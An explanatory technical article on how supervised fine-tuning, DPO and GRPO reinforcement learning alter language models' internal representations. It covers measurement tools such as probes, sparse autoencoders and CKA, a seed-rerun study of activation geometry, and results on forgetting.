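# How supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning change a language model's internal representations

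## The training methods and what it means to change a representation

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it in two phases, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may answer a question, or it may follow it with five more questions, as a school worksheet would. Post-training is all the later training used to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Most of it consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL).

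Post-training's effects on what a model writes are easy to observe, but its effects inside the network are harder to establish. Pretraining gives the model internal representations, which are patterns of activity that encode properties of the text such as its language, its topic or whether a sum is correct. Post-training might replace these representations, shift them slightly, or leave them unchanged and alter how the rest of the network uses them.

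Base-model training and post-training are no longer clearly separate, which matters for any claim that something "was already in the base model". Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base-model training, so their base model had been trained on assistant-like text before post-training began.

### Activations, features and readout

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

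$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell, \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation that enters the layer. The attention term $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ brings in information from earlier tokens, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores are converted to probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the account of the residual stream as a channel that layers read from and write to. Because layers add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays available later unless another layer cancels it.

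A feature is a direction in this $d$-dimensional space that stands for one recognisable property. Why a direction? *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the usual reasoning: a later layer can get at the property by projecting the activation onto the direction, and the length of the projection gives the property's strength. On this picture an activation is roughly a sum of a few features,

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j f_j$$

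where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ its strength, zero for most features on most tokens. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all stand at right angles and they interfere a little. The same paper treats all this as an assumption that still needs evidence.

Researchers look for features mainly with two tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations on labelled texts and then tested on new texts. If it succeeds, the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not have a separate feature for it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A linear probe on the sum of the two will seem to have found a "red triangle" feature that the model never formed. More generally, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via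 Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points to proofs that a transformer's activations, treated as exact real numbers, preserve everything about the input. A strong enough probe could therefore recover any property of the text from any model. Probes are useful for measuring how easily a property can be decoded, and comparing two models makes sense only with the same kind of probe on both.

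The other tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of strengths $z_j$, mostly zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as the sum above. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses about 32,000 features for the 768 numbers per token in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The features an SAE finds are only candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a feature's name is justified only after a causal test, such as subtracting the feature's contribution from the residual stream and checking whether the output changes.

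Readout is the later computation that turns a represented property into an answer. *Talking Heads* found that, in two language models, early layers wrote features into a few directions of the residual stream and later layers read them out.

### What each method trains on

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and $|y|$ its length. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$ given $x$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce a loss.

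SFT uses a dataset $D$ of prompts with example answers, written by people or by other models, and its loss is the one from pretraining:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Every token of the example becomes more probable.

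DPO descends from an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$, less a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution to that problem: the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant for the prompt. Turn the equation round and the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the standard model of preferences (Bradley–Terry), only the difference between two rewards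 decides which answer a judge is likely to prefer. The prompt term cancels, and nobody needs the separate reward model any more. What remains is a loss on pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

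The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each step pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, scaled by a factor that shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so the factor is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If training then doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the factor drops to 0.2 with $\beta = 1$, but only to about 0.47 with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference model. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable.

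GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, starts from prompts alone. The model itself samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and something scores them. In reinforcement learning with correctness rewards (RLVR) that something is an automatic check, worth 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

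$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The loss weights every token of the answer by this one number:

$$L_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further from 1 once it has moved by more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ again penalizes distance from a reference model. If the model is updated only once after each round of sampling, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

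Suppose a model samples four answers to the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and only one arrives at the correct answer, 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answer with weight 1.73 and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong answers with weight 0.58. This is crude because, if a wrong answer has three good steps and a slip at the end, the update makes the good steps less probable too.

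The exact weights depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the squared deviations by three instead of four makes it 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes this sensitivity in general terms. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the weight of rare outcomes, so a single correct answer among 64 would get a weight of about 7.9. Ettinger and colleagues omit this step for that reason, which gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 in the example. When all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

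For the same multiplication problem, SFT would supply a complete solution, perhaps in a style the model would never have produced, and raise the probability of every token in it. DPO would supply two solutions and train the model to favor the preferred one over the other. GRPO uses only the model's own four attempts, each scored 0 or 1.

### Who wrote the text, what counts as bad, and what holds the model back

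*DeepSeekMath* describes each method as moving the log-probability of some tokens by some coefficient. The methods differ in where the tokens come from and how they set the coefficient. Whether a method uses a reference model is a separate question.

| Method | Who wrote the training text | Text that the loss pushes down | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | people or other models | none | none |
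| DPO | the reference model in the original recipe; often other models | the rejected answer | always, inside the loss |
| GRPO | the current model | answers below the group average | a KL penalty in the original; many later versions drop it |

Training is on-policy when the current model has just generated the text it trains on, and off-policy otherwise. The method alone does not always determine which it is. SFT, for example, can use the model's own correct answers. DPO on a fixed set of pairs is off-policy even when an earlier copy of the model wrote them. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Their reinforcement learning is only roughly on-policy, because sampling and training run in parallel on different machines and the copy that generates the text lags slightly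 behind the one being trained.

*DeepSeekMath* tests whether it matters which model writes the training answers. It compares two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, both fine-tuned on correct answers only. One version trained on answers sampled from the starting model, and the other trained on-policy, with answers sampled from the model as it stood at each moment. The two did equally well on mathematics benchmarks early in training, but the on-policy version later pulled clearly ahead. GRPO did better still, but it added both a penalty for bad answers and a graded reward, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped. The comparison measured only benchmark scores, not changes inside the models.

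On-policy training cannot reward outputs that the model never produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only complete success. Training raised Qwen2-7B's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9%. Qwen3-8B had not produced the quotation once in 10,000 samples before training, and it still did not afterwards. They then gave partial credit for intermediate steps on a competition mathematics problem. A model that had solved the problem in 4% of attempts reached 92% with partial credit, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues take this as proof that RL can teach behaviour with almost no basis in the base model. That seems somewhat overstated, because the model could already solve the problem occasionally. They also trained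 a variant whose success rate they had first reduced to zero. It stayed at zero under both rewards, although with partial credit it did recover some of the intermediate steps.

Clay and colleagues describe RL as moving probability around within the pretrained distribution, and they attribute this to the KL penalty, which ties the model to its starting point, the reference model. Ettinger and colleagues removed that penalty and saw no instability. If a model trained without the penalty still stays close to its starting point, there must be another reason, perhaps that it trains only on its own outputs.

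"Reasoning tuning" does not belong in the table because it names a goal that developers reach by different methods. The goal is a model that writes a long chain of thought before its answer. According to the updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL with rule-based rewards directly to a base model. The model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports SFT on thousands of example conversations, then RL, then another round of SFT, then RL again. Developers can also use SFT alone, on chains of thought from a stronger model. Readers can therefore learn little about RL from a finding about "reasoning models" unless they know which of these methods produced the model.

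### How the same behaviour can come from different changes inside

An early view was that post-training does little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, and human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

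Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* objects to the word "superficial" because RL on mathematics problems raises scores across a range of reasoning tests, which is more than a change of format. It still keeps the idea that training mostly draws out what the base model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the hypothesis measurable. They look for the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a certain score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for a strong score. Getting the best out of a base model could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this by orders of magnitude. Program length measures how much information the adaptation needs, but not where in the network that information ends up, because a small program can change either a representation or a readout.

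A change in behaviour also doesn't show how the model's representations changed. Rafailov and colleagues say that a good model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. In an example with invented numbers, the model's activation carries two features when such a claim comes up, familiarity with strength 2 and truth with strength −1. The readout adds them to get a score of 1, which the logistic function turns into a 73% chance of asserting the claim. After training, the score is −1 and the chance is 27%. Several different internal changes could have produced this drop.

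- The representation changed. The same text now produces familiarity 0 and truth −1.
- The readout changed. The activation is still 2 and −1, but later layers now give familiarity no weight.
- The model enters different states. It now opens its answers with "Contrary to popular belief", and after those words the base model's activation, too, would have had familiarity 0.

A count of assertions would show the same drop in each case. The last route does require some change to the weights to make the new opening more probable, but that change may affect only the first few tokens and leave the representation of the claim as it was.

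Real results have the same ambiguity. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL made the majority vote over many sampled answers more accurate without raising the chance that at least one of them was correct. The paper concludes that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. That is quite possible, but a new readout or a shifted representation could produce the same results.

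One can tell the routes apart by giving both models the same passage and comparing their activations. If the models differ only in which states they enter, their activations will agree on this passage and differ only when each model writes its own text. Comparing the models on their own outputs therefore can't separate a changed representation from a changed habit of writing. If the activations agree on the same passage but the answers still differ, the readout has changed. Patching is a more direct check. It copies the base model's activation at some layer into the post-trained model and lets the later layers run. If the old answer returns, the change lies at or before that layer, and if the new answer stays, the change lies after it. The distinction between representation and readout depends on the layer chosen, because the layers that read out layer 10 include those that build the representation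 at layer 20.

A claim of *rebuilding* should meet three requirements. First, on identical text, either a probe trained on the base model fails on the post-trained model while a new probe of the same kind finds the property along a different direction, or the new probe finds a property that no such probe could find before. Second, interventions show that the new direction drives the answer and the old one no longer does. Third, the change is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. *Perturbing* means that the old probe still works with little loss and the old direction still drives the answer, but the representation has drifted somewhat in position or strength. If the answers have changed without any such drift, training has changed how the model uses the representation, not the representation itself.

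A probe trained on the old model can fail on the new one even if the representation was not rebuilt. If training rotated the whole space and the later layers adjusted to match, every old probe would break while the computation stayed the same. Before calling a representation new, researchers should therefore check whether a single linear map, fitted on separate texts, carries the old directions onto the new ones. The result may also differ between properties of the same model. For example, its representation of arithmetic could drift while its representation of refusing a request is replaced.

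## How internal change is measured, and how much of it is noise

To compare two models, researchers run both on the same texts and record the activations in two tables, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension. They then measure how much the tables differ. Studies of post-training share three such measures: the overlap between subspaces, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and the overlap between sets of sparse features. Each can miss a large change or exaggerate a small one. Even a good measure needs a baseline, because two runs of the same training recipe also produce models that differ.

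### Overlap between subspaces

A property may occupy several directions in activation space. In that case, researchers take the few directions along which the relevant activations vary most and compare the subspaces they span. They do this with principal angles, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) defines one after another. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to all the earlier pairs.

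Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix $U^\top V$, and the average of their squares is the projector overlap:

$$\mathrm{ov}(U,V) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

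Take a toy model with four-dimensional activations. In the base model, the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) span the subspace for some property. After training, the directions are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Then

$$U^\top V = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

so the angles are 0° and about 53°, and the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Is that a lot? Two random subspaces have an expected overlap of $k/d$, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes, which is 0.5 here, so 0.68 is not much better than chance. With 2,048 dimensions the chance level would be about 0.001, and an overlap of 0.68 would mean that most of the subspace had survived.

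The overlap doesn't measure changes inside the subspace. If training swapped the directions for truth and familiarity, the overlap would stay at 1, but every old truth probe would now measure familiarity. The overlap can also give a false alarm, as old probes can, because it falls if the whole space rotates. It also depends on how many directions are kept. If that number equals the dimension of the space, both subspaces are the whole space and the overlap is 1 whatever training did. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), the size of the overlap between behaviours varied with a dimension setting of the analysis, although the ordering of the relationships stayed stable.

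### Centred kernel alignment

CKA gets around the rotation problem by comparing texts instead of directions. For each model it takes the similarity of every pair of texts, and then it asks whether the two models agree on which texts are alike. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations on the same $n$ texts, with each column shifted to have mean zero, the linear version is

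$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Rotating either space or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately let other invertible linear maps change it. They proved that an index unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same score to any two full-rank representations when there are at least as many dimensions as texts. Such an index would be useless with 500 texts and 2,048 dimensions.

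High-variance directions dominate CKA because the formula squares the covariances. Suppose familiarity has variance 10 across the texts, truth has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If training replaces truth with an unrelated property of variance 1, CKA is still 100/101, or 0.99. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) also attributes this insensitivity to the squaring. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), describes a test in which CKA still indicated high similarity after researchers had removed enough principal components from a representation to lower the model's accuracy by over 15 percent.

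Outliers cause the opposite error. According to the survey, moving a single data point in one of two identical representations can reduce their CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports near-zero scores when 2% of the points are moved far enough. It finds the same weakness in a CKA variant that counts only pairs of near neighbours. *RL's Razor* (2025), which compares SFT and RL, defines both this variant and ordinary CKA.

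CKA is also harder to interpret if models pack in more features than they have dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) showed that the score then depends on how each network packs its features as well as on which features it has. For two networks that encode the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions but pack them independently, the expected score is roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Two heavily compressed networks with identical features can score lower than two less compressed ones that share only some. The problem should be milder when comparing a base model with its post-trained descendant, because the descendant starts with the base model's packing. Still, a drop in CKA might come from repacking the same features rather than from learning new ones.

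### Overlap between sets of features

The third measure needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers encode both models' activations with the same SAE, list the features (or pairs of features) active in each model, and compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. Using the same SAE matters because two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features (Paulo and Belrose, cited in the rerun study discussed below). Crosscoders instead learn a joint dictionary of features for both models, but they can produce spurious "new" features.

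The lists stay the same when the dictionary does not represent a change, or when a feature that was already listed doubles in strength. But a tiny change in an item just above the cutoff counts as a full replacement if it pushes the item off the list. Set overlap and angles can also disagree. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares separately fine-tuned translation models and finds that they activate largely the same neurons, but that the dominant directions in their upper layers diverge substantially.

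### Retraining the same recipe with new seeds

Most comparisons of a base model with a post-trained one use a single training run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked how much a second run of the same recipe would differ from the first. Every run started from the base model Qwen3-1.7B and trained it on function calling, in which the model must write a correctly formed call to a piece of software.

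Chen and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for SFT and DPO. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them, here 0.37% of the parameters. The SFT runs made one pass through 900 examples, in 29 update steps. DPO used 398 pairs of a correct call and a wrong one that the base model had written, and they took measurements after 12, 29 and 60 steps. In the first version of the DPO data, all 900 rejected answers were rambling chains of thought, so DPO would have learned to prefer short answers over long ones. They noticed this before training and rebuilt the set. Their GRPO runs updated all the weights for 100 to 300 steps.

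The measure is an overlap between sets of feature pairs. Chen and colleagues fed each model 500 passages of general text and recorded the activation at the last token in layers 14 and 22. An SAE trained only on the base model turned each activation into 50 active features out of 32,768. For every passage they multiplied the strength of each active feature in layer 14 by that of each one in layer 22, kept the 2,000 largest products, and averaged over the passages. The 10,000 pairs with the largest averages are the edges of a co-activation graph, in which an edge means that two features tend to be strong together. The distance between two models is then

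$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

where $E$ and $E'$ are their edge sets. A distance of 0.06 means that about 310 of the 10,000 edges differ.

The rerun band is the range of distances between runs of the same recipe. A contrast is the distance from the base model to one trained model, and it lies outside the band if it is larger than every distance in the band.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Contrasts outside the band |
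|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| LoRA-SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Full-parameter SFT, 29 steps | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| LoRA-DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| LoRA-DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| LoRA-DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

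LoRA-SFT replaced roughly 295 to 315 edges. Two SFT runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 175 to 195, so seed variation could account for more than half of the change in a single before-and-after comparison. The rest is a repeatable effect, which also appeared on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs. DPO's contrasts are at the edge of its range of seed variation at every step count, and five times as much training did not move them further. GRPO's contrasts are within its range of seed variation.

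The choice of measure changed the result for DPO but not for SFT. When Chen and colleagues scored the same runs with CKA, every SFT contrast again lay outside the band, but none of the four DPO contrasts at 29 steps did. Three of those four lay outside it when the measure was how strongly each feature fires. The SFT result also held against the GRPO band when they replaced the SAE with random directions, so it concerns the geometry of the activations and does not depend on the SAE's features.

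### What a handful of reruns can certify

The SFT contrast for the run that Chen and colleagues examined most closely lies 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. This is weaker evidence than it would be in an ordinary significance test, because the standard deviation is calculated from six distances among only four runs. They also prove that $k$ reruns can't establish a p-value below $1/(k+1)$ with this method, however large the effect.

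If training changed the graph no more than a rerun does, the base model would behave like one more run, and together with the four reruns it would make five interchangeable checkpoints. The test is positive if the base is further from each of the four reruns than any of them are from one another. Only one checkpoint can be the odd one out in this sense. If A and B both were, A would be further than B from a third checkpoint C, and B would also be further than A from C, which is impossible. Each of the five is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the base has at most a 1/5 chance of being it.

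Lowering the bound on $p$ to 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 LoRA-SFT runs, and all 20 contrasts lay outside the band, which gives $p \le 1/21$. As they point out, the assumption behind the bound is debatable, because every run starts from the base model, so the base is not just another run.

Comparing two recipes takes less compute. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base model than all four DPO runs. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the probability of a complete separation in either direction by chance is at most 2/70, or 1/35. This is evidence that the recipes differ, but not that the SFT objective changes a model more than the DPO objective, because the SFT runs also had a learning rate ten times as high, different data and different dropout settings. We would expect the higher learning rate alone to move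 the model further.

### False signatures

Some apparent effects of training are already present in the base model. In the graph of the GRPO model, the top 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the total edge weight, and the base model's figure is nearly the same, at 42.7%. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the base graph's weights among its edges, the figure fell to 33%, so someone who compared the GRPO model only with this shuffled graph could have reported that RL concentrates the network on a few hubs. A matched-base control avoids this mistake because it counts only the change from the base model, measured with the same dictionary on the same texts, as an effect of training.

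An earlier draft of the study claimed that concentration rises with model size, from 51.1% to 84.0%. The first number came from a different, much smaller model. The second was the share held by the top 1% of all features in the dictionary, including inactive ones. The 8-billion-parameter model's dictionary was also twice as wide, so its top 1% held 655 features instead of 328. When the top 1% is taken from active features only, its share falls from 42.7% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 35.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Another common statistic, the average number of active features per token, cannot change because this SAE always activates exactly 50.

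The third error arose because Chen and colleagues built some graphs on one type of GPU and some on another. With those graphs, the number of DPO contrasts outside the band was 0 after 12 training steps, 2 after 29 and 4 after 60, so more training seemed to cause more change. When they rebuilt the graphs on a single type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. Two graphs of the same untrained base model, built on different GPUs, were 0.037 apart. The likely cause is rounding, which reorders edges close to the cutoff.

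I think that figure is the most informative one in the study's appendix, because it is as large as the distances for DPO and GRPO. Almost any small disturbance may reshuffle the edges near the cutoff by about this much. If so, DPO's flat curve from 12 to 60 steps may only show that the measure had reached its noise floor.

### A causal test of the moved edges

A graph of features that are active together does not show which features drive which. Of the edge weight that was present in the base model and all the GRPO runs but missing after SFT, 63% led to a single layer-22 feature, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. To test whether SFT had cut this feature's inputs, Chen and colleagues deleted the contributions of the layer-14 features at the other end of those edges. This made the layer-22 feature 4.9% stronger in the base model and 5.7% stronger in the SFT model, so the causal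 link was no weaker after SFT.

They then ran a larger test on 4,816 new passages, with the analysis fixed in advance. They picked out the layer-14 features with edges only in the SFT graph and those with edges only in the base graph. In each model, they replaced one set's contributions at a time with those from a different passage and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. If SFT had built a new mechanism from the SFT-only features, the shift from replacing them, relative to the shift from replacing the base-only features, should be larger in the SFT model than in the base model.

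With 10,000 edges, disrupting the features that appeared only in the SFT graph shifted the SFT model's output 12 times as much as disrupting random features that fire equally often (3.5 times by median). But these features were already influential before training. With 5,000 edges, disrupting them shifted the output by a KL divergence of 0.55 in the SFT model and 0.58 in the base model. At both graph sizes, their effect relative to that of the base graph's set was slightly smaller in the SFT model than in the base model, whereas a new mechanism should have made it larger. With 2,000 edges the test was unusable, because disrupting the base graph's set affected the base model less than disrupting random features did. The change from SFT exceeds rerun noise, but this test gives no causal evidence that SFT built new mechanisms.

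### How far the results reach

The SFT runs lasted 29 steps on 900 examples of one narrow task. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which narrow fine-tuning left a strong bias in the activations, which largely disappeared when ordinary text was mixed into the training data. Their SFT signature may be a bias of this kind. Only Qwen3-1.7B went through the full set of comparisons, and the study does not cover long RL runs on mathematics with larger models.

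The main SFT and GRPO runs also differed in which weights they could change. Full-parameter SFT moved the graph far beyond its own band and about five times as far as LoRA-SFT with the same data, number of steps and learning rate, so SFT's effect does not depend on LoRA. It also moved the graph about eight times as far as full-parameter GRPO, though the two differed in objective, data and length of training.

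GRPO could have changed the model even though it falls inside the band. Suppose every GRPO run replaced the same 90 edges and another 90 of its own. Each run would then differ by 180 edges from both the base and any other run. Every contrast would fall inside the band, although half of each run's change was common to all of them. The actual band is also wider than seed noise alone would make it, because the runs differ in length and one had a modified reward.

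GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%, so the model's computation on such problems must have changed. The graphs come from general text, where that change may barely show. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on function-calling prompts, but the distances between reruns varied about 25 times as much there, and even SFT no longer stood out.

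## What the training objectives predict, and what the weight updates show

Theory gives a reason to expect RL to change a model less than SFT does. RL is on-policy, so it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can make the model more likely to produce answers it would almost never have written.

Suppose a base model is given the prompt "Name a prime number between 10 and 16" and answers 11 with probability 0.6, 13 with probability 0.1 and 15, which is wrong, with probability 0.3. If every SFT example answers 13, the model learns to always answer 13. RL rewards 11 and 13 equally. In its simplest form, it samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and fits the model to the rest. Among those, 11 is still six times as common as 13.

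| Model | 11 | 13 | 15 (wrong) | KL divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| SFT on examples that all say 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| RL, idealised | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 |
| RL, if it settles on one answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

All three trained models are always right, but SFT has moved much further. No model that is always right can be closer to the base than the idealised RL model. If $p$ is the base distribution, $S$ the set of correct answers and $q$ any distribution over correct answers only, then

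$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term depends only on the base model's chance of being right, which is 0.7 here. The first term is zero only if $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$, the base distribution with the wrong answers removed. *RL's Razor* proves this and uses it to prove a theorem that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, converge to the always-correct model closest to the starting point. The theorem assumes that each update fits the filtered answers almost exactly, and that the family of possible models has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack.

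Real gradient steps depart from the ideal even in this toy case. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training raises 11's score six times as much as 13's because the model samples 11 six times as often, so 11's lead grows. This produces the last row of the table, where the distance of 0.51 is still far below 2.30. But SFT on examples that all said 11 would end up in the same place, so the prediction depends on the source of the training text, not on the SFT loss itself.

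### Distance from the base model and forgetting

*RL's Razor* also makes the empirical claim that how much a model forgets about other tasks when it learns a new one depends on the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ between the base model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task. By this account, the training method affects forgetting only through this divergence. The theorem uses the opposite order, so it supports the claim only indirectly.

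The cleanest test used a small image classifier. The network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. Written answers can likewise be correct in many ways. After pretraining on digits and pictures of clothing, the network trained further on digits alone, and its loss of accuracy on clothing measured forgetting. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for each parity. When *RL's Razor* plotted forgetting against KL divergence, SFT and RL runs fell on one curve, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the curve explains) of 0.96. The $R^2$ was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of weight change, and 0.52 and 0.55 for measures of activation change.

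A correlation like this could have some other cause, so the study calculated the correct labels closest to the base network's own predictions and ran SFT on them. These labels kept the trained network close to the base network, and it forgot less than it did under RL. RL's advantage can therefore be explained without any special protection against forgetting.

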